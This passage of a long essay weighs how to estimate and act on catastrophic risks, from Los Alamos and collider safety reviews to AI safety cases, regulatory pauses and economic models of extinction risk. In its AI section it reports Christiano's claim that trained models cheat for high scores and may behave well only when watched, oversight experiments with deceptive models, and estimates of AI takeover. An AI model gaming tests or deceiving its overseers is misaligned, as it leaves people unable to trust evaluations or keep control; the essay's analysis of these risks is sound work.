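The designers worked at Los Alamos, where physicists had calculated eight years earlier that no bomb could ignite the air. They understood nuclear reactions as well as anyone alive and knew that lives were at stake, but they were still wrong by a factor of about two. Whether a safety argument survives an error that large depends on its margin. The earlier report's "safety factor" fell to about 1.6 at the very highest temperatures, so the error would have more than used it up. But reaching those temperatures would have required fissioning a thousand tonnes of uranium, and a factor of two would not have nearly closed the gap between that and a real bomb.

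### Estimating the two unknowns

The formula needs the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, and no report supplies either.

For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues suggest judging the theory, the model and the calculations separately. Suppose we are 99.9% confident in the theory, 99% confident that the model applies it properly and 99.5% confident in the sums. (The percentages are invented.) The chance that all three are right is

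0.999 × 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 0.984

so the chance of a flaw is about 1.6%, most of it from the model. That also shows where more checking would help most.

A second argument helps too, as long as it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's work on black holes for combining arguments in this way. Physicists expect the black holes to evaporate, and even if they don't, the existence of old stars is evidence that the danger is limited. But the same two people assembled both arguments and used much of the same physics, so the arguments' flaws are not fully independent. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a "red team" to try to show that there is a danger.

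The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. One approach is to ask what a sensible person would have believed without the report. Without any calculation about strangelets, for instance, a physicist would still have known that nobody had ever seen one and that several unlikely things would have to be true for one to be dangerous. This estimate should use the same meaning of "flaw" as the estimate of how likely a flaw is. If every rounding error counts, flaws are common but rarely matter, so combining their frequency with the danger from the rarer errors that overturn the conclusion exaggerates the risk.

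The table shows how far the two guesses can move a claimed risk of one in a billion.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | 1 in 100 chance of a flaw | 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 90 million | About 1 in 900 million |

Only in the last cell is the claim roughly right.

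Ord and colleagues applied this to the LHC. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths and that the safety review had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster if the review was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, and concluded that the review should not be treated as final. This was a good reason to ask for more work, but not evidence that the LHC was dangerous, since nobody had an argument for a figure above 0.15% either.

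### Does this condemn everything?

In practice, the formula makes a difference only when there is a plausible mechanism for disaster, which is close to Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. That works for pencils because nobody can describe how either choice would lead to disaster. It would not have justified running the LHC so easily, because physicists could describe how a collider might destroy the Earth, and nobody had a comparable explanation of how leaving it switched off might do so.

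An opponent of a technology can still pick large numbers for both unknowns and get an alarming answer, and nothing in the formula prevents this. But the formula also applies to claims that a halt is safe. A government report that a five-year halt would cause no deaths may also contain a mistake, and the delay might be much more harmful than the report claims.

The paper's own argument might be flawed as well, as the three philosophers admit. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In the first example, the risk would then be

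0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times what the report claimed.

### Why survival is weak evidence

If calculations are so fallible, people might rely on experience instead. They could argue that natural disasters that destroy whole planets must be rare because the Earth has lasted for billions of years.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) explains why Earth's survival does not show that cosmic disasters are rare. If such disasters destroyed 999 of a thousand inhabited planets, astronomers on the last one would see that their planet had survived and might conclude that disasters hardly ever happen. But they would see the same thing if disasters were rare, because nobody can observe that their own planet was destroyed long ago. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for being an observer limit what anyone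 can observe.

To get around it, Tegmark and Bostrom looked at objects whose destruction would have left people alive to notice. Astronomers can still see the planets from Mercury to Neptune and detect their gravity, so none of them has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Many stars have survived for more than 10 billion years. This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light and kill any observers the moment they could first see it.

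Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate how often vacuum decay could occur naturally. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet. If a catastrophe strikes any given region of space once every τ years on average, the chance that the region survives for t years is e^(−t/τ), which falls quickly over time when τ is small. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions would survive long enough to form late planets, and most observers would live on early ones. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that if τ were below 1.1 billion years, the chance of living on a planet that formed as late as the Earth did would be less than 1 in 1,000. They therefore put the natural rate at no more than about one catastrophe per billion years. They combined this limit with the Brookhaven review's conclusion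 that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, and put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

Adrian Kent, who had criticised the earlier collider reviews, replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the date of the Earth's formation is not evidence about most of these dangers. An asteroid can destroy a planet only once it exists, so early and late planets have the same chance of surviving the few billion years after they form. Frequent asteroid strikes would therefore not make late planets any rarer among planets with observers. Kent is right about asteroids, and about black holes and strangelets, which would probably have drifted away before a planet formed. His objection is weaker for vacuum decay, the one case that depends on the Earth's age, because a region that had decayed could presumably never form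 a planet.

His second criticism is harder to answer. The factor of 1,000 rested on assumptions that physicists found likely. On more cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven reviewers' own evidence supported only a factor of 10, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰. Nobody had shown that the chance that the cautious assumptions were correct was anywhere near as small as 10⁻¹². Ord and colleagues later described this kind of mistake. Tegmark and Bostrom made it while correcting a different flaw in the safety case for Brookhaven's collider, which had already been running for five years.

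Tegmark and Bostrom also say that their limit does not in general cover disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as nuclear war. The existence of old planets is not evidence about the risk of those disasters. Humanity's survival so far isn't either, because no one would be alive to observe the alternative. Smaller accidents are better evidence because people survive to record them, and Ord and colleagues recommend testing any estimate of the risk of a great disaster by checking what it predicts about smaller ones.

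### What AI developers can show

The physicists' arguments relied on theories that other experiments had tested and, for colliders, on collisions that had already happened in space. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a more capable model will do, and no natural experiment to draw on. Witt (2025), in *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, points out that physicists realised within months of discovering fission that it could be used to make a bomb, whereas AI experts still disagreed after a decade about which dangers were real.

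Developers' evidence comes mostly from behavioural tests, in which they give a model tasks and record what it does. If a model passes all of 10,000 tests, a developer can be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than 3 times in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that still allows up to 30,000 failures. This may be acceptable if the failures are wrong answers about train times, but such tests cannot show that a model will never do something irreversible.

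The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises lectures by Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI models. Christiano argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. If he is right, a good test result may show that a model is safe, or only that it behaves well when doing so can earn a score, and more tests of the same kind won't distinguish between the two.

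Developers can present their evidence in a safety case, which is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. This definition comes from *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which follows an existing standard and traces the practice to the nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service. One type of safety case, the inability argument, is meant to show that a model isn't capable of causing a given harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites a template for it from the UK AI Security Institute.

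Suppose an inability argument implies a one-in-a-million chance that a model will enable a disastrous cyberattack. If there is a 5% chance that the tests missed an ability the model has, and a 1% chance of disaster in that case, the total risk is about 1 in 2,000. These numbers are invented too, but 5% is not a large allowance for error in a young science. A safety case can still be valuable even if nobody believes its final number, because it states each assumption so that outsiders can challenge it. It also shows when the argument no longer holds, as when next year's model has the ability that this year's lacked.

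This limit is serious when each generation of AI models is meant to be more capable than the last. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' safety plans will work. He expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, so evidence from today's models might be as poor a guide to later ones as lithium-6 was to lithium-7. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency Aria, doubts that the missing science will arrive soon. In Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI*, a Romanian account of an interview he gave, he says that economic pressure leaves too little time to develop a guarantee of reliability, and that the next best thing is to control and limit the harm.

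### A Compton constant for AI

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, who had worked with Bostrom on natural catastrophes, urged AI companies to attempt a calculation anyway, as physicists did before the first atomic bomb test. It also reports that his own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls the probability that people lose control of superintelligent AI the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton's supposed limit on the chance of igniting the air. The paper gives that limit as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's interview, and calls the story apocryphal. Bethe said that Compton had made his number up, which makes the name a poor choice for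 a careful calculation.

The paper also applies the arithmetic of repeated ruin to a series of new systems. If p is the chance of losing control each time and τ is the time between systems, the chance of still being in control after t years is

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

If p is 10%, the chance of avoiding the loss falls to one half after about 6.6 years with a new system every year, or about 13 years with a new system every two years. Slowing down postpones the loss, but only a smaller p makes it unlikely in the long run.

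No one has a reliable value for p. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how well weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones, but they acknowledge that their experiments were simplified and that they instructed models to act deceptively instead of training them to. They present the work as a first step and call for more realistic experiments.

Most of the estimates people give are personal judgements. Engels and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers the chance negligible, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 10% to 20%. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*, Geoffrey Hinton gives 10% to 20% for extinction within a few decades and admits that this is a gut feeling. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute in Berkeley, gives more than 50% within one decade. Christiano puts the chance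 of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Tegmark said "way above 50%" for losing control in the next few decades, assuming a completely unrestrained race. These estimates cover different events, periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

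Critics of such numbers say they have no objective basis. Astronomers who estimate the chance of an asteroid strike agree about gravity and disagree only about measurements, which better telescopes can improve. People who estimate the risk from AI disagree about how a disaster would happen, or whether one could, and the same test result can fit both views. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this is a difference of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, had no large statistical trials either. When people can't avoid a choice, they have to use rough estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. The paper adds that the usual worry about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

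High estimates do have one advantage over low ones, which is that they can survive a lot of doubt. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Tegmark's argument is worthless, and that the risk in that case is 0.1%. The total is then

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. But this assumes that his argument has a 10% chance of being right, and he can't earn that by naming a large number. Someone who finds his reasoning far less plausible will get a far lower total.

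A calculation of safety would be most useful if it used the method of the Los Alamos report, in which physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger and still found that the air would not burn. They could do this because they knew which assumptions made a fire more likely. For AI, nobody yet knows which assumptions are sure to exaggerate the danger, except the assumption that the model is dangerous, and that is what the calculation is supposed to test.

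### Irving's coin flip

Irving (2026) argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, 3 October) that people should stop waiting for a better estimate of the risk. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He uses the figure to show that several basic disputes about AI remain open, and is "not claiming precision". He doesn't expect anyone to resolve these disputes before it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

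When a probability of 50% mainly expresses unresolved disagreement rather than a measurement, someone equally unsure could say 10%. Irving's conclusion doesn't depend much on the difference, since a 10% chance of killing everyone would also be a powerful reason to stop. It depends more on his claim about timing, which implies that decisive evidence will come only with the disaster, if at all. But IBTimes UK reports that analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, expect any threat of extinction from AI to develop slowly enough for people to respond. If they are right, people will have time to learn from smaller failures first.

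A pause would not answer the open questions by itself. Some of them concern how systems beyond human intelligence would behave, which researchers can't observe until someone builds one. During a pause, they would have to rely on theory or experiments on existing models, and nobody can say how long it would take to find answers that way.

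## When does waiting teach enough to be worth its cost?

People who call for a pause usually hope to learn something during it. Two papers from 1974, one by the French economist Claude Henry and one by Arrow and Fisher, showed how to value that chance to learn. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that people could develop now or later but could never restore. For example, a government can flood a valley for a reservoir next year as easily as this year, but it can't undo the flooding. If botanists may discover a medicinal plant there in the meantime, waiting a year has what economists call option value, even for a government that currently expects to flood the valley.

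### What is a year of waiting worth?

Suppose again that a safe technology is worth 100, a dangerous one costs 1,000 and halting is worth 0. If the chance of danger is 5%, going ahead now is worth 45. Suppose also that a year's delay reduces every later gain or loss by 10%. If the year reveals the truth, the government will go ahead only if the technology is safe, so waiting is worth

0.95 × 90 = 85.5

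If the year reveals nothing, the government will take the same gamble a year later, for

0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 900 = 40.5

Let q be the chance that the year reveals the truth. Waiting is then worth

85.5q + 40.5(1 − q) = 40.5 + 45q

which is more than 45 when q is above 10%.

In this formula, 45q is the option value and 4.5 (45 − 40.5) is the cost of the delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, criticised another economist for confusing the option value with the net benefit of waiting. The option value is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn, but waiting is a mistake if the delay costs more than the option is worth. They also warned against replacing an uncertain payoff with its average, a common shortcut in cost-benefit analysis. An analyst who does this will compare 45 with 40.5 and conclude that waiting is never worthwhile.

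The chance of learning that makes waiting worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of danger.

| Chance of danger | Value of going ahead now | Value of waiting if the year reveals the truth | Chance of learning the truth needed for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 89.1 | 99% |
| 2% | 78 | 88.2 | 43% |
| 5% | 45 | 85.5 | 10% |
| 8% | 12 | 82.8 | 2% |

In all four rows the government would go ahead if it learned nothing, so only bad news can change its decision. Research that could confirm the technology's safety but never reveal a danger would be worthless to it. Above about 9%, the government would halt anyway, so it loses nothing by waiting, and only good news is valuable.

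The same arithmetic shows when to stop waiting. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and each year of research has a 20% chance of finding the danger if there is one. If the first year finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 4%. A second year is then worthwhile if research has more than a 15% chance of finding a danger that exists. The chance is 20%, so the government should wait again. If the second year also finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 3.3%. A third year would be worthwhile only if research had more than a 22% chance of finding the danger, so the government should go ahead.

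### Reasons to wait less

So far the government could only say yes or no. When it can choose how much to allow, the prospect of learning more can justify less caution now. Suppose a useful chemical builds up permanently in a lake and kills all the fish if the total passes a limit, which is equally likely to be 2 tonnes or 10. The nearby town refuses to risk the fish, and each extra tonne it uses in a year is worth less to it than the one before. If the town will never learn the limit, it should use 1 tonne this year and 1 tonne next year. If chemists will find the limit before next year, it should use more than 1 tonne now, because there is an even chance that the limit is 10 tonnes and plenty will be left for next year. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the amount used each year, the town should use about 1.3 tonnes now.

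Epstein (1980) gave a sufficient condition for irreversibility and the prospect of learning to justify more caution in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied goods whose consumption may cause damage later in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. They found that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly they respond to an uncertain future by saving more. In the formula economists use most often, one more unit of consumption is worth c^(−γ) to somebody who already consumes c. Risk aversion is then γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Climate economists usually set γ at 1 or higher.

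Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, therefore think that the prospect of learning is only a weak economic reason for early caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that learning favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, though not when people strongly resist shifting consumption from one year to another. This dispute is mostly about amounts, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit. It counts less against a pause when even a small step might be catastrophic. In the lake example, the town never uses more than 2 tonnes before it knows the limit.

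A restriction can also have unrecoverable costs. The OECD notes that equipment built for a single purpose, such as a fishing fleet, is hard to convert. If a government orders factories to install special filters and the danger proves imaginary, the money is gone, so delaying the rule also has option value. Even the prospect of a rule can discourage inventors. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when manufacturers faced a possible extension of their liability.

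A pause may also become permanent. With a 5% chance of danger and a 20% chance of learning the truth, a year's pause is worth 49.5, compared with 45 for going ahead. Going ahead is better if the chance that the pause never ends is more than about 9%.

### Learning by waiting

People can learn about a technology simply as time passes, or by using it more. Economists who assume that people learn as time passes tend to recommend delay. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) imagine an economy with many sectors, such as banking and education, that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up language models even after teachers found that pupils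 were learning less.

In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and the rest follow as people become more confident.

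Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and that the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, every sector should have switched after about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, the switch should take almost 60 years. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because, in this model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with the gains still to come when growth is fast. The published version (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) limits this result to cases where the damage is large.

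The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on the doubtful assumption that people learn at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman adopted this assumption mostly for simplicity, though they argue that people can often recognise misuse before a technology has spread everywhere. They also acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and that nobody has good values for the model's parameters. If some harms appear only when the technology is used, people could know little more after 40 years of caution than they did at the start.

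### Learning by doing

Gans assumes the opposite, that people learn whether AI is harmful by using it. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted it. That chance rises from zero when nobody uses AI to 100% when everyone does.

Suppose AI is worth 100 per period if it is safe and costs 1,000 per period if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If people can stop using AI after the first period, then with p as the chance of harm, full adoption is worth

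100 − 1,100p + 0.9 × 100 × (1 − p) = 190 − 1,190p

This is positive when p is below about 16%. Without learning, the limit would be 9%, so when p is between these limits, the chance to learn justifies adopting a technology that would otherwise look too dangerous.

If adoption is irreversible, learning makes optimists more cautious and pessimists bolder. At an 8% chance of harm, a government that expected to learn nothing would let everyone adopt AI at once. With learning by doing, it should start with about 58% of users, which leaves some of them unharmed if the news is bad. At 10%, a government that expected to learn nothing would allow no adoption, but now it should start with about 44% in order to learn. (These percentages come from working through Gans's payoffs, because the formulas in the manuscript contain slips.)

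In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. His model supports this only if harm is proportional to use, so that an experiment on 1% of users does at most 1% of the damage of full adoption. If one copy of a harmful system could do as much damage as a million, a small experiment would be almost as dangerous as full adoption. Gans is mostly thinking of harms like lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he regards catastrophic risk as a concern about a future kind of AI.

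How much people learn from a small trial also matters. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that a developer can test a system on a limited group and withdraw it afterwards. If κ is the number of users needed to learn something for certain, a test on n users succeeds with probability

(n/κ)^α

where α is below 1. If α is one half, testing on 1% of κ gives a 10% chance of learning something, and testing on 25% gives a 50% chance. The first users teach the most, so a small trial is always worthwhile when the system looks too risky to release to everyone.

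Guerreiro and colleagues ask whether a government could leave the trial to the developer and tax any harm that results. This works if both expect the same amount of harm. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax and will release too much too soon. The government could correct the tax if it knew what the developer believed, but the developer could lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it is. They therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, and after a trial it decides whether to allow a wider release. They cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos model as a real example of a limited trial, because Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026 before any wider release.

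Fisher and Hanemann compared the two ways of learning in 1985. They agreed that the case for some development is stronger if people can learn only by developing. An oil company, for instance, can't know what lies under the sea floor until it drills exploratory wells. But they thought people could reduce most uncertainty about environmental damage without developing anything. Biologists, for example, can study the plants in a valley without flooding it.

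AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. A developer can test whether a model can write a computer virus without releasing it, so a pause in deployment would not prevent that research. The effect on children of growing up with AI tutors is more like the oil, since no laboratory can reproduce it. A pause in training might prevent some research, because some dangers may exist only in models nobody has built yet.

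### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning in one model. A technology has a level, such as its number of users or how far its developer has scaled it up. In each period, a firm can raise the level or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. The technology is either good or bad, and raising the level increases the benefit if it is good and the harm if it is bad. People learn as the level rises and as time passes. Some discoveries may require both, such as a side effect that takes years to appear in a large population. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and possibly much more.

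The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it may capture an outsized share of the gains or because other people may suffer most of the harm. In the model, the firm's payoff is a convex function of society's, so its gains grow faster than society's and its losses grow more slowly.

Koh and Sanguanmoo study a simple cap instead of the more complicated taxes a regulator could impose on the firm. In each period, the regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she ran the firm herself with only her own information. The firm pays nothing up to the cap and may not exceed it. The cap is adaptive because it depends on what the regulator has learned so far. For example, she might allow 10,000 users in the first year, then raise the cap to a million if nothing worrying happens. If something does, she might leave it at 10,000, which amounts to a pause.

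The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly how much it likes risk, so for each policy she considers the combination of the two that would be worst for society. According to the first theorem, no policy does better in its worst case than the adaptive speed limit.

The proof starts with a firm that knows no more than the regulator. No policy could then give society more than the regulator would achieve by running the firm herself, so her result is the most that any policy can guarantee. The proof then shows that, under the speed limit, a better-informed firm never leaves society worse off than this, because it either goes up to the cap, as the regulator would have done, or has a reason to stop short.

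Suppose the firm counts society's gains double, so that a good technology is worth 200 to it and a bad one still loses 1,000. If it has to choose once and for all, it will hold back only when it thinks the chance of danger is above about 17%. Society would want it to hold back at anything above about 9%. So whenever bad news stops the firm, society would want it to stop too, and society benefits from the firm's extra knowledge. Most of the proof extends this reasoning to many periods, in which the firm may also hold back because it expects to learn more later.

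The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to her policy. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, she can't switch to another policy that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best worst case. Some other policies have equally good worst cases but charge the firm more for stopping early than for continuing. The regulator would want to drop such a charge, because a firm that discovered a danger would be more willing to stop without it.

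These are strong results for such a simple rule, but they assume a lot. The regulator must be able to observe the level and enforce the cap. The firm must like risk at least as much as society does, because a cap can't make an overcautious firm go faster. The regulator also needs a probability that the technology is bad and a good idea of how she will learn more about it. The results allow for the worst case only in what the firm knows and how much it likes risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge in an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), that there is some tension in a regulator who trusts her own probabilities completely but assumes the worst about what the firm might learn. If the chance of danger is unknown, the theorems show what kind of rule to adopt but not where to set the cap.

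Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that to democratic debate. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. But the pause might have been worthwhile even if the systems later proved harmless. A better test is what people could have expected to learn in those six months.

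### When is a small trial informative?

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes introducing a new technology as a social experiment, because people discover some of its effects only by using it. He thinks such an experiment can be acceptable if, among other conditions, the people in charge contain the risks, scale up in small steps and remain able to stop.

Containment matters most when a harm can spread. A trial isn't small just because it starts with a few gene-drive animals released on the mainland, or with ten outsiders given an AI model that any of them can copy.

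Even a well-contained trial can miss a rare harm, just as an AI model can pass 10,000 tests and still fail occasionally. A short trial can also miss harms that develop slowly. Asbestos can take decades to cause cancer, so a one-year trial would not have revealed the danger, even with more people enrolled.

Small trials are most misleading when the danger appears only above a certain scale. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, it swayed from side to side under the crowds. Engineers found that the bridge hardly moved until the number of walkers reached a critical point, and then the swaying grew quickly. A test with twenty walkers would have been safe, but it would not have revealed the swaying. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that we learn the most from the first few users, so their formula doesn't fit this case.

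Engineers can still find a threshold like this by scaling up in small steps. If they add ten walkers at a time, they will see the bridge start to sway and can ask everyone to get off. But this works only because a bridge sways before it breaks and the walkers can leave. If a technology gives no warning before it does irreversible harm, small steps only delay the harm, unless people use the extra time to study the danger in some other way.

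## How much delay is worth how much danger?

A delay can be dangerous even if nothing new happens during it. If existing AI models are already dangerous, every month of waiting carries some risk, and people have to weigh that risk against the danger the wait removes.

### Adding up the danger

A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. People can add up the hazards of successive months, which they can't do with probabilities. If the hazard is 0.01 a month, the cumulative hazard H over a year is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe during the year is

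1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.11

or 11%. For small hazards, H and the probability are nearly equal, but they soon diverge. An H of 0.69 means a 50% chance of catastrophe, and twice as much, 1.39, means 75%. No finite H makes catastrophe certain.

### The danger of staying and the danger of moving on

A mountaineer risks a storm every night she spends on the mountain and a fall on every stretch she climbs. If she climbs more slowly, she spends more nights there but climbs the same stretches. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished these two kinds of danger in *Superintelligence*, and the economist Li Gan (2026) applies the distinction to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. State hazard is the danger an existing model poses in each month of use. It adds up over time because each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the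 danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far the developer advances, not on how long that takes.

Suppose a developer plans ten new models, one a month. Each new model adds 0.02 of step hazard, and each month adds 0.005 of state hazard. (The numbers are invented.) The cumulative hazard is

10 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.25

which means a 22% chance of catastrophe. If the developer takes two months over each model instead, it is

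10 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.30

or a 26% chance. Slowing down has added ten months of state hazard without removing any of the steps.

Delay helps only if people use the time to protect themselves. Suppose the developer pauses for six months before the first new model, and the pause adds 0.03 to the total hazard. If researchers learn nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises to 24%. If they find a way to halve every later hazard, the total is 0.03 + 0.125, and the chance falls to 14%. The pause breaks even if researchers reduce the later hazards by 12%.

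A permanent halt would end the steps, but the state hazard would continue unless people also stopped using the existing models. If that hazard stayed at 0.005 a month, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would reach 95% after 50 years.

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) build on this point. According to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), they show that faster technological progress can lower cumulative risk when standing still is not safe. Aschenbrenner had made a related suggestion in 2020, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that people live in a "time of perils", when they can build doomsday technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would shorten this period. For example, if the period would otherwise last 100 years, with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year,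 the total chance is 18%. Getting through it in 50 years at the same annual risk reduces the total to under 10%.

This is a good argument against assuming that a slower path is always safer, but it works only if the danger ends once technology is advanced enough and hurrying doesn't make the steps much more dangerous. In the example, faster progress saves 0.1 of cumulative hazard, so hurrying would be a mistake if careless work added more than 0.1 of step hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also treat technology as a single quantity that moves faster or slower, but a government could halt one kind of AI and still let people develop vaccines and better defences against cyberattacks.

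### How much growth is worth a chance of extinction?

Even if AI adds to the danger, people might accept some risk for its benefits. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) asks how much. In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow much faster but brings a constant yearly chance of human extinction. A planner who wants to maximise people's welfare decides how many years to use it. As people get richer, extra goods add less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying, so the planner eventually stops. If people are already rich enough, or the yearly risk is high enough, the planner never starts.

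If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, the planner uses it for 40 years under log utility, a common assumption about welfare. Consumption grows by a factor of 55 in that time, roughly as much as in the last 2,000 years, according to notes on a talk by Jones published by Markus Academy (2023). The cumulative hazard is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, so the chance of extinction is about a third. Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, that he found this surprising.

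The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility. With log utility (γ = 1 in economists' formula for risk aversion), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is 2 or more, utility has an upper limit, and Jones finds that the planner becomes far more cautious.

A one-off choice shows why. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, and a year of life today is worth 6 times what a person consumes in it. If AI multiplies consumption by 55, a year of life is worth 6 + ln 55, or about 10, with log utility. People should then accept a chance of extinction x as long as

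(1 − x) × 10 > 6

so x can be as high as 40%. With γ = 2, a year of life after AI is worth only 6 + (1 − 1/55), or about 6.98, and the highest acceptable x is 14%. Even infinite consumption would raise the value of a year only to 7, which makes almost no difference to x.

| Curvature of utility | Highest acceptable chance of extinction if AI multiplies consumption by 55 | The same if AI also doubles people's remaining years |
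|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 40% | 70% |
| γ = 2 | 14% | 57% |
| γ = 3 | 8% | 54% |

The figures in the last column are much higher because both the risk and the benefit are measured in years of life. A person with 40 years left who could have 80 might reasonably accept almost a 50% chance of dying now, if she values every year equally. Jones's model likewise implies that people should accept little risk for an AI that makes them richer, but much more for one that lets them live longer by curing cancer and heart disease.

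Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They study AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and may take over the most important decisions. They find that, with what they consider realistic risk aversion, a planner who can't eliminate the risk of extinction may prefer not to develop such AI at all. This result reverses only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer.

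### Surgery or Russian roulette?

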